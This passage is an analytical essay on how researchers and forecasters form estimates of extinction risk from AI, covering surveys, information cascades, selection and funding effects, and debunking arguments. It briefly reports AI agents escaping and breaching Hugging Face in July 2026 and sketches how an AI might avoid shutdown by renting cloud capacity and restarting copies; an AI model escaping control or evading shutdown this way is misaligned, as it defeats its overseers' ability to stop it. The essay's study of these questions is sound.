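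The answer format also affected the average. People chose from seven ranges, and moving up one range in the middle of the scale added 20 points. If 29 people moved up by 20 points and six moved down by 20, the average across all 89 would rise by about five points. The recorded rise of 6.4 points therefore came mostly from a minority of people who moved by about one range, while 61 percent chose the same range again.

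### What the forecasters think now

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first round to repeat an earlier question, which the panel had answered in the summer of 2025. Repeating questions should eventually show whether the groups are converging.

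The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the median member of the public gave 35 percent, although the public reports more worry about AI than experts do.

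Fifty deaths is far short of extinction, but the panel also considered an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress was so rapid that AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives these figures only for experts, so we can't tell whether superforecasters' estimates of the most extreme dangers have risen to match.

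The written explanations resemble the arguments from 2023. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a tenth of humanity had died.

Panel figures need careful reading. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, it presented the answers to one question as ordinary forecasts, but the question had asked people to predict what the panel itself would later conclude. The comments there show that readers noticed the error and the Institute corrected the text.

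### Which cruxes have moved

Most of the cruxes from 2023 won't be resolved until 2030, but some have already shifted, most clearly on what AI can do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025. On AI progress, however, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary summary.

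Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of progress less, but it doesn't settle who is right about extinction. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics said that most advances in ability would barely affect their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's estimate stayed at 0.12 percent whether or not AI met the project's test for coding. The sceptics were waiting for AI to show dangerous behaviour, so a mathematics medal could surprise them without changing their estimates.

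Governments have moved a little toward restricting AI. In the June 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the forecast's criteria because the models had already been released. It also wasn't the enforced international pause that would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate to 9 percent. In September, Dario Amodei's call for slower development brought the idea closer to the mainstream, but no international agreement to pause followed.

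There is little sign that peers are changing their views. Soares is one of the five researchers whose views mattered most to the concerned, and in 2026 he was touring with a book that says everyone will die. If he doesn't halve his estimate, three of the other four would have to halve theirs for the concerned group's crux to come true. The superforecasters' crux requires their median estimate of extinction to reach 5 percent, and we can't tell how close they are from their 70 percent estimate for a far smaller disaster.

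The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by escaped AI agents bears most directly on the METR question. Sceptics had asked for a real demonstration instead of another theory, and the breach was closer to one than anything available in 2023. But the question requires evidence that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world, and breaking into a company doesn't show all three. A reader of the Institute's summary had already asked in 2024 what would count as avoiding shutdown. It might be enough for an AI to rent space from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever one went down, or it might have to break into secure private computers and run itself there, which would be much harder.

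## How far do AI researchers take their views on risk from one another?

Forecasters and AI safety researchers told the Forecasting Research Institute that a change of mind among their peers would affect their own views more than almost anything else that could happen by 2030. Whether they should follow their peers depends on how those peers formed their opinions. A poll of a hundred chemists would show the same agreement whether each had run the same experiment and got the same result, or one had run it and the other ninety-nine had read her paper. Their agreement is strong evidence in the first case, but in the second it adds little to her result.

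Researchers can come to share an opinion through selection, deference or incentives. Selection means people join a field because they already hold its beliefs. Most people who work in animal shelters, for example, liked animals before they applied. Deference means adopting an opinion because respected colleagues hold it, as a junior doctor might prescribe whatever the senior consultant prescribes. Incentives are rewards from funders or employers for holding or expressing an opinion. They can work without anyone being dishonest, because a funder can hire people who already agree. All three can spread true or false beliefs, both among sceptics and among people worried about AI.

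### How two people can decide for everybody

An information cascade is an extreme case of deference. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how a cascade can form even when everybody behaves sensibly.

Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and researchers announce in turn which they think it is. Each has run a test that is right two times in three. They hear the earlier announcements but don't see anyone else's test result. If the evidence seems evenly balanced, they go with their own test.

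The first researcher announces her own result. If the second researcher's test disagrees with hers, he has one result on each side, so he announces his own too. The first two announcements therefore reveal two test results. If both are "dangerous", the third researcher will say "dangerous" even if her own test said "safe", because she has two results against one. Nobody can learn from her announcement what her test found, so the fourth researcher and everyone after him are in the same position she was. If the first two announcements differ, they cancel out, and the third researcher starts again as if she were the first.

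| First two tests | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone after them gives the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone after them gives the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The next two researchers start again |

A correct cascade is four times as likely as a mistaken one, so the group ends up wrong one time in five. That is better than the one time in three for a researcher working alone, but adding more people doesn't improve it. By the tenth researcher there is a 98 percent chance that a cascade has begun. If 101 researchers had voted in secret instead, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

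A cascade breaks easily because it is based on a lead of only two test results. Those two results make "dangerous" four times as likely as "safe", so a newcomer whose test is right more than four times in five should trust that test over the crowd. People can also break a cascade by publishing their evidence along with their conclusions. If the hundredth researcher shows everyone a test result of "safe", the lead falls to one, and the next researcher's own test matters again.

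Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students play this game in the 1990s, using coloured balls and the same two-in-three odds. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where one was possible. AI researchers are better placed than those students because they can read each other's arguments. The model fits them best when they pass on a risk estimate without the reasoning behind it.

One AI researcher's estimate of the risk may have influenced another's in September 2026. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in support of Jacob Coxon's warning. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill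 Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Both men used the 10 percent figure for the same period, so Hinton may have been commenting on a number already in the news, and the two estimates may not be independent.

But Hinton didn't learn to worry from Coxon or Hubinger. He had already told the BBC in 2024 that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20 percent. The order in which people speak may differ from the order in which they formed their beliefs. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI scientists signed in 2023, says that voicing concern about the most severe risks is difficult and aims to make it easier. If researchers had been keeping quiet, a run of public warnings would reveal opinions they already held, whereas in a cascade people's own evidence stays hidden. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human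 extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Now" suggests that he had changed his mind, but the cause could have been new evidence, his colleagues or both, so he might fit either description.

Collecting opinions anonymously is one way to limit deference. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated each risk privately, then saw their peers' reasoning and could revise their answers. This method limits the pressure to conform, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these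 aren't estimates of extinction. The answers weren't independent after the first round, but the experts were responding to their peers' reasons rather than their reputations.

### Who stays to argue

Selection can also affect which arguments people hear. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, says in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that a small, intelligent community has put a lot of work into arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put as much into arguments that it isn't. To explain this, he quotes a member of his forecasting group, who says that someone whose first reaction is that the risk must be below one in a million will probably go and do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in a field they consider mistaken.

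To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 1,000 researchers hear the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 100 find it convincing. If half of those 100 and 1 percent of the other 900 go on to work on the subject, the field will have 50 believers and nine doubters. About 85 percent of its specialists will be convinced, compared with 10 percent of everyone who heard the argument.

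Doubters who leave don't go on to develop their objections. Sempere has heard advocates say that each newcomer rejects the case for doom for a different reason, so each has to be persuaded separately. The advocate may win every conversation, but nobody has collected the objections and spent years strengthening them. Sempere's colleague compares this to Christian apologetics, where believers have answers ready and most unbelievers have never studied the subject. He also remembers that defenders of evolution had a similar stock of replies to creationists, and they were right. Selection therefore makes the agreement among most specialists weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

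Sempere also describes feeling social pressure to accept Nate Soares's argument that splitting AI risk into a series of steps produces estimates that are too low, though he would have preferred to give it only some weight. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried, and he suspected that leading figures there treated high estimates as the rational ones. He had also been involved with a rationality camp for young people, and he thinks that taking people away from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, true or not. An instructor told him that the camp had separated from its parent organisation after 2019 and had been trying to reduce such problems.

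This is one man's experience, and he warns that he is largely reacting to views he met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody holds now. He himself put the chance of doom at roughly 10 percent. His complaint was mainly about people who are almost certain, such as an acquaintance who gave doom by 2070 a 96 percent chance. Selection and social pressure therefore explain very high estimates better than they explain why researchers worry at all. Self-selection can make a big difference, as it probably did for the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

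### Forums, prizes and funders

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student could discover AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people she met there, win a prize they judged and then take a job funded by the same funders. Selection, deference and incentives would all have affected her, and it would be hard to tell which had mattered most.

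Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in the same journal that year. They trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and argue that these have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, wealthy supporters of these ideas have funded both the companies that build AGI and the people who warn about it. James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and objecting that it lumps together movements that disagree with each other and include people on the political left. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it better explains why people think AGI is important than why some of them fear it, since others shaped by the same ideas want to build it as fast as possible.

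Funders can also pay for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had spent heavily on AI safety, held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. The winners included an essay arguing that an AI was less than 1 percent likely to deceive its makers about its goals by default, and another arguing that investors in financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon. This is some evidence against the idea that funders reward only alarm, although a few prizes are a small incentive compared with years of salaries.

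AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, has also been criticized over its funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some of its money has come from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, and that some researchers suspect this influenced the survey's questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that her colleagues hold varied beliefs and that she has written one of the best pieces on the case against AI causing extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money goes to paying participants $50 each, which should make the sample less biased.

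Paying respondents is a good answer to the claim that the survey was designed to get a particular result. It is less reassuring that funding was easy to find. Funders may be generous to this kind of work because they already think the risk is important, in which case they don't need to pressure anyone.

### Why a sceptic might want to be right

Selection should affect sceptics too, because someone who thinks AI will kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career improving it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But someone can be optimistic about AI's potential without believing that it is safe. A researcher who expects AI to become enormously powerful may fear it more than one who thinks progress will soon stall.

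Professional identity gives researchers another motive to reject warnings about AI. Someone who has spent twenty years teaching computers to recognise tumours would find it painful to conclude that her field might destroy humanity. In a 2021 paper, Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks doom is almost certain, surveyed the objections to AI risk and looked for their causes, including conflicts of interest. He also compared people who doubt AI risk with people who doubt other scientific findings. That comparison assumes part of what he needs to prove, because nobody has measurements of the chance of extinction by AI comparable to the century of temperature records that climate change deniers reject.

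Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was more careful in 2018. He described how tobacco and chemical companies had paid to spread doubt about the harm their products caused, and argued that technology companies would have a strong profit motive to do the same with superintelligence. But he thought scepticism about superintelligence had been mostly honest debate until then. He was warning about what companies might do later, so his paper gives no reason to suspect a particular sceptic of bad faith.

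If commercial interest shapes researchers' opinions, those who work for companies should worry less about AI than those at universities. A survey by researchers at University College London (UCL) allows a rough check. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2 percent at universities and research organisations. But they were more likely to name job losses (9 percent compared with 7) and hype (7 percent compared with 4), although both worries are awkward for a company selling AI. Karanam adds, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that existential risk was equally common as a main worry in companies and universities. Employers may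 affect how researchers feel about critics of AI more than whether they fear extinction.

Views on AI risk can cluster among people with similar jobs in ways that self-interest doesn't explain. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. The highest answers, between 60 and 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Mathematicians don't obviously benefit from predicting catastrophe. The three may have persuaded each other, or each may have independently found the same arguments convincing.

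### Companies that warn about their own products

Leaders of AI companies have warned that AI could be dangerous, although the history of tobacco suggests that companies will deny the dangers of their products. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If those warnings are a form of advertising, the profit motive can explain both reassurance and alarm, so we can't use a company's statements to test whether profit motivates them.

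People who leave these companies provide a better test, because they no longer gain if warnings work as advertising. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI, including human extinction. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking out. Several signed anonymously, which they would have had little reason to do if warnings were good for business. We can't tell from the letter how common such views are, since the most worried employees are the most likely to sign or resign.

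Coxon said when he resigned that the builders' fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is one man's report of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the executives' public statements understate what they believe. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were locked in a race to get there first. If he is right about Anthropic, its commercial incentives are changing what its employees do without making them less afraid.

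Researchers at AI companies and independent academics sometimes publish their concerns together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses a process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Its co-authors include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academics such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This mix makes it harder to attribute the paper's concerns to one employer or funder. But co-authors read and revise each other's drafts, so the more than twenty names on the paper shouldn't be counted as that many independent judgements.

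### Ten percent or three percent

Two large surveys seem to contradict each other about what AI researchers think. In the fourth of its surveys, published in September 2026, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results. For the other survey, the UCL team asked researchers to write down their single biggest worry about AI.

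| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | December 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Whom the team invited | 19,874 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online |
| Answers analysed | 1,580 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered the question about worries |
| Type of question | A probability of extinction or similar | An open question about the main worry |
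| Result | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 3.4% named existential risk |

These results are compatible, because a researcher can think AI has a small chance of causing extinction and still worry most about something else. Among AI Impacts' own respondents, 83 percent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 percent thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. If they had been allowed only one worry, many would presumably have chosen something other than extinction.

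Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Most thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI and how it would affect society, but 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. We can't infer much about the field as a whole from such a small, informal sample.

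The UCL team's figure also depends on how they sorted the answers. Existential risk came sixteenth in their list, but even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent of answers. They put another 4.0 percent in a separate category for "alignment and control", which included making sure that AI obeys human values. Some answers may have fallen into both categories, so the two together would account for between 4.0 and 7.4 percent. That is at least as many people as named privacy or regulation, but fewer than named misinformation.

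AI Impacts' question has attracted more criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to answer it. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. The extinction question in the table doesn't state that assumption, but his wider objection still applies. Asking about extinction makes people treat it as a serious possibility, and the survey didn't require them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI was supposed to kill everybody.

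Researchers' probabilities are unstable. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers, chosen at random, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the median answer was 5 percent to the first question and 10 percent to the second. Mentioning a cause seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

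Wording can make a far bigger difference than that. AI Impacts discusses an earlier study in which one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that nobody knows which format produces better answers. She adds that people who had a tiny number in mind but felt they had to use whole percentages would have put 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is fair, but people's opinions can't be very firm if the format can change their answers a millionfold.

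The apparent doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024 should also be read with care. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a modest share of respondents raise their estimates. AI Impacts also acknowledges that some respondents had disasters other than extinction in mind, and that describing the result simply as a risk of extinction can mislead.

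We can infer little from either survey about the people who didn't answer. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might not have opened the survey. The response rate was 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Across the three versions of the extinction question in 2024, 51 percent of 1,489 people gave at least a 10 percent chance. That is about 760 people, or roughly 4 percent of those invited. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3 percent of those invited.

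AI Impacts has tried harder than most to rule out this kind of selection. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Its best evidence comes from researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, and their median answer was also 5 percent.

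That result makes selection a poor explanation for the 5 percent figure, but deference could still explain much of it. One of the answers these people could choose was "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who has never thought about a question but answers "5 percent" must either have guessed on the spot or be repeating something they heard. The figure can't have come entirely from headlines about the survey, because the first survey, in 2016, already found a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts could test how readily researchers follow each other by showing a random half of them their colleagues' median before asking for their own estimates.

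## Does knowing where a belief came from count against it?

Researchers' opinions about AI risk depend partly on who joins the field, whom they respect and who pays them. That doesn't settle whether the opinions are true. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream isn't evidence about a molecule, but benzene is a ring. Philosophers call it the *genetic fallacy* when someone accepts or rejects a claim only because of where it came from.

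### Bulverism

In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism", and Futility Closet (2023) reprints the main passage. Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and thinks he has a large balance at the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying Lewis's state of mind won't show whether it is right. If the sum is wrong, it then makes sense to ask what led Lewis to make the error.

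Lewis thought people had got into the habit of explaining why someone holds a belief without first checking whether the belief is wrong. He called this *Bulverism*, after its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume his opponents were wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

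Both sides of the AI debate engage in Bulverism. Shyam Sankar's remark about a "doomsday cult" is an example unless he can also support his claim that the predictions have no technical basis. The reply that sceptics think AI is safe only because they want it to be is another. When Robin Hanson attributed fear of AI to othering, a reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, accused him of "psychologizing people's legitimate concerns". Another reader asked, more usefully, how the diagnosis should change anyone's forecast of whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

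Knowing where a belief came from shouldn't by itself count against it. But Hanson has a separate reason for doubting that disaster is near. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he writes that the arguments for an early apocalypse require too many unlikely things to happen together. People can debate that argument without knowing anything about those who are afraid.

Lewis's example works because anybody can redo the sum. If nobody could, and the only evidence of the balance were Lewis's word, it would matter a great deal whether he was prone to wishful thinking. People who can't evaluate the arguments about AI are in much the same position, because they mostly have to rely on what others tell them.

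### Origins that do undermine a belief

The philosopher Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) begins with a case in which explaining where a belief came from does not count against it. White believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory both causes and justifies the belief.

Other explanations are more damaging. Another philosopher, Richard Joyce, imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that she took the pill, and has no other evidence, should stop relying on the belief until she checks a history book, even though Napoleon did lose. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. It uses the origin of a belief to show that the believer has no good reason for it, without showing that it is false.

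Real cases are less clear. G. A. Cohen studied philosophy at Oxford, where he learned to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, and realized that he probably would have too if he had gone there. Someone who became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area might similarly wonder whether she would be as worried if she had moved somewhere else.

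The pill would have produced the same belief whoever had won at Waterloo, whereas Tom would probably have chosen a different name if his baby had been a girl. This suggests that an origin undermines a belief to the extent that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true.

### The test in numbers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from AI is high, and then a community of researchers warns that it is. In 100 possible worlds, then, the risk would be high in 10 and low in 90. Suppose also that the community warns in nine of the 10 high-risk worlds. How much its warning should count depends on how often it would also warn in the low-risk worlds.

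| Chance of a warning if the risk is low | High-risk worlds with a warning | Low-risk worlds with a warning | Chance of high risk after a warning | Chance of high risk if nobody warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 54 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 25% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the community warns in 36 worlds, and the risk is high in nine of them (25 percent). The calculation is shorter with odds. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9. A warning is three times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so the odds become 3 to 9, which is also 25 percent.

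If the community would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not AI is dangerous, its warning leaves the chance of danger at 10 percent. A critic who proves that these people would be frightened whatever AI was like has shown that their fear isn't evidence, but he hasn't shown that AI is safe. To lower that figure, he would need separate evidence about AI, or a reason to think the community is more likely to warn when there is no danger.

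The starting figure also matters. Someone who begins at 0.1 percent and has the bottom row's level of trust in the community should end up at only about 0.3 percent. If a person's 10 percent came from the community's earlier warnings, she can't treat it as an independent starting point and has to ask what she would have thought without them.

The test measures what a belief adds as evidence, not whether anyone should hold it. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gave the example of a man who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it has reached the basement. If the bag had caught on something halfway, he would still believe it. We therefore learn nothing new about this bag from his belief, but the belief is reasonable because rubbish chutes nearly always work.

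The chances in the table are hard to estimate because nobody can rerun history with a harmless version of AI to see who would still warn about it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that people in the field sometimes warn when the danger is small. But Eliezer Yudkowsky welcomed the idea of superhuman AI before he came to fear it, and some of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project lowered their estimates. People who would warn no matter what they learned would be less likely to change their minds like this.

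### When borrowing is safe

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) that most of what we believe comes from what other people tell us. Most people who know that sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth have never measured it. Their belief is still well founded, because astronomers have measured the distance in several ways and engineers use the result to steer spacecraft. If the figure were badly wrong, somebody would have noticed, and it would be unlikely to appear in every textbook.

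Testimony (what other people tell us) is much weaker evidence when the speakers share a source. Suppose three communities, each as reliable as the one in the bottom row of the table, reach their conclusions independently. The first warning raises the chance from 10 to 25 percent, the second to 50 and the third to 75. But if the second and third communities are only repeating the first, the chance should stay at 25 percent. People in an information cascade can easily make the mistake of counting repeated warnings as new evidence. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared this sort of mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

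The other weakness is a lack of checking, because warnings about AI usually combine claims that others can check with claims they can't. Outside investigators examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a newspaper reader can accept the main facts with some confidence. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. Someone who accepts both claims from the same researcher has much better grounds for believing the account of the break-in, and its accuracy doesn't make the forecast equally reliable.

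### Judging an argument by the people it attracts

Some people who don't trust themselves to judge a clever argument look at who believes it instead. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski defended this approach in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his website, Idle Words. He asks his audience to imagine people in funny robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Someone who takes the *inside view* judges their arguments, and may find them irresistible after an hour. Someone who takes the *outside view* notices that the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult.

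Cegłowski isn't guilty of Bulverism, because he argues about AI before he turns to the people who fear it. He points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so intelligence might not give a machine much power over us. He also had a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing video games, which he takes as a sign that a clever machine might have no ambition. He then says that believers multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, admire each other for outlandish ideas and imagine themselves as heroes saving the world. Their beliefs also offer them four routes to immortality, which he thinks satisfy religious impulses.

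He has good reason to be cautious, because he is easily persuaded. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about fringe theories while driving home at night, and he sometimes became convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read a series of crackpot histories and believed each one in turn. The histories contradicted each other, so Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his feeling of being convinced.

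This applies the probability test to the listener. If a skilled speaker would convince you whether or not he was right, the fact that he convinced you isn't evidence that he is right. But that is an equally good reason to distrust a very funny talk against AI risk. Alexander didn't conclude that fear of AI was a delusion, and he later helped write *AI 2027*.

Several of the habits that Cegłowski describes are effects of the belief. He asks what kind of person someone becomes by sincerely believing in AI risk, and he dislikes the answer. That could be a reason to keep such people away from power, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. A true belief can also change someone for the worse, as when a man becomes unbearable after learning that he will inherit a fortune.

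Other habits matter more for the test. If a group admires its members for having outlandish ideas, it would probably produce frightening ones even if AI were safe. That is a reason to give its warnings less weight and, in the extreme case, to go back to the starting estimate.

The UFO example is convincing mainly because many groups have predicted alien visitors or the end of the world, and none has been right. Warnings about AI resemble those predictions in some ways, but they also resemble scientists' warnings about their own technology, which have a more mixed record. Cegłowski opens his talk with one such warning, from physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. He calls this a legitimate concern, and says they could trust the calculation that ruled it out because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands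 advanced AI that well, so warnings about it are harder to confirm or dismiss.

Matthew Graves of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a point-by-point reply to Cegłowski in January 2017. Cegłowski suggests that very clever people may be especially vulnerable to believing in AI risk. If so, no number of distinguished believers could count in the belief's favour, which is a problem for his argument. The believers have also changed since 2016, when it was easier to describe them as an odd group from Silicon Valley. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Anyone who dismissed the risk in 2016 because of who believed in it should be less dismissive now.

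People still pass on Cegłowski's argument, not always accurately. He compared AI risk to string theory, which he called "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) quotes this remark without its last four words, so a reader who borrowed his opinion from the article would not know that he had limited the claim to the technology of 2016. By the time the article appeared, researchers were regularly running experiments on how AI agents behave. These experiments can show whether agents deceive people or ignore instructions, though not whether AI will kill everyone.

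### The same test for sceptics

Suppose a community of sceptics says that the risk from AI is low, and would say so with probability 0.9 if the risk were low. Someone who starts with a 10 percent chance that the risk is high has to ask how likely the sceptics would be to say the same if it were high. If that probability is also 0.9, their reassurance is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 10 percent. If it is 0.6, the chance falls to about 7 percent, and if it is 0.3, to about 4 percent.

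Sceptics might offer reassurance about AI whether or not the danger is real. They may work for an AI company, be proud of their field or dread the possibility that AI is dangerous, just as Turing suspected that some people denied machines could think because they dreaded the idea. They may also rely on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but people could have said it just as truthfully the year before any sudden disaster, so repeating it every year adds no new evidence.

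The same test applies to Cegłowski's outside argument, which he hoped would "vaccinate" his audience. The people who first notice a strange danger may well be strange themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group as odd as the one he describes would form with probability 0.7 if the risk were low and 0.5 if it were high. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the risk was high should then make a modest reduction, to about 7 percent, after learning about the group.

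The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did better in one respect, because they said in advance which events would make them more worried. People who do this are less likely to hold the same opinion regardless of the facts. But most of those events haven't happened, so we don't know whether the sceptics would change their estimates as much as they said they would.

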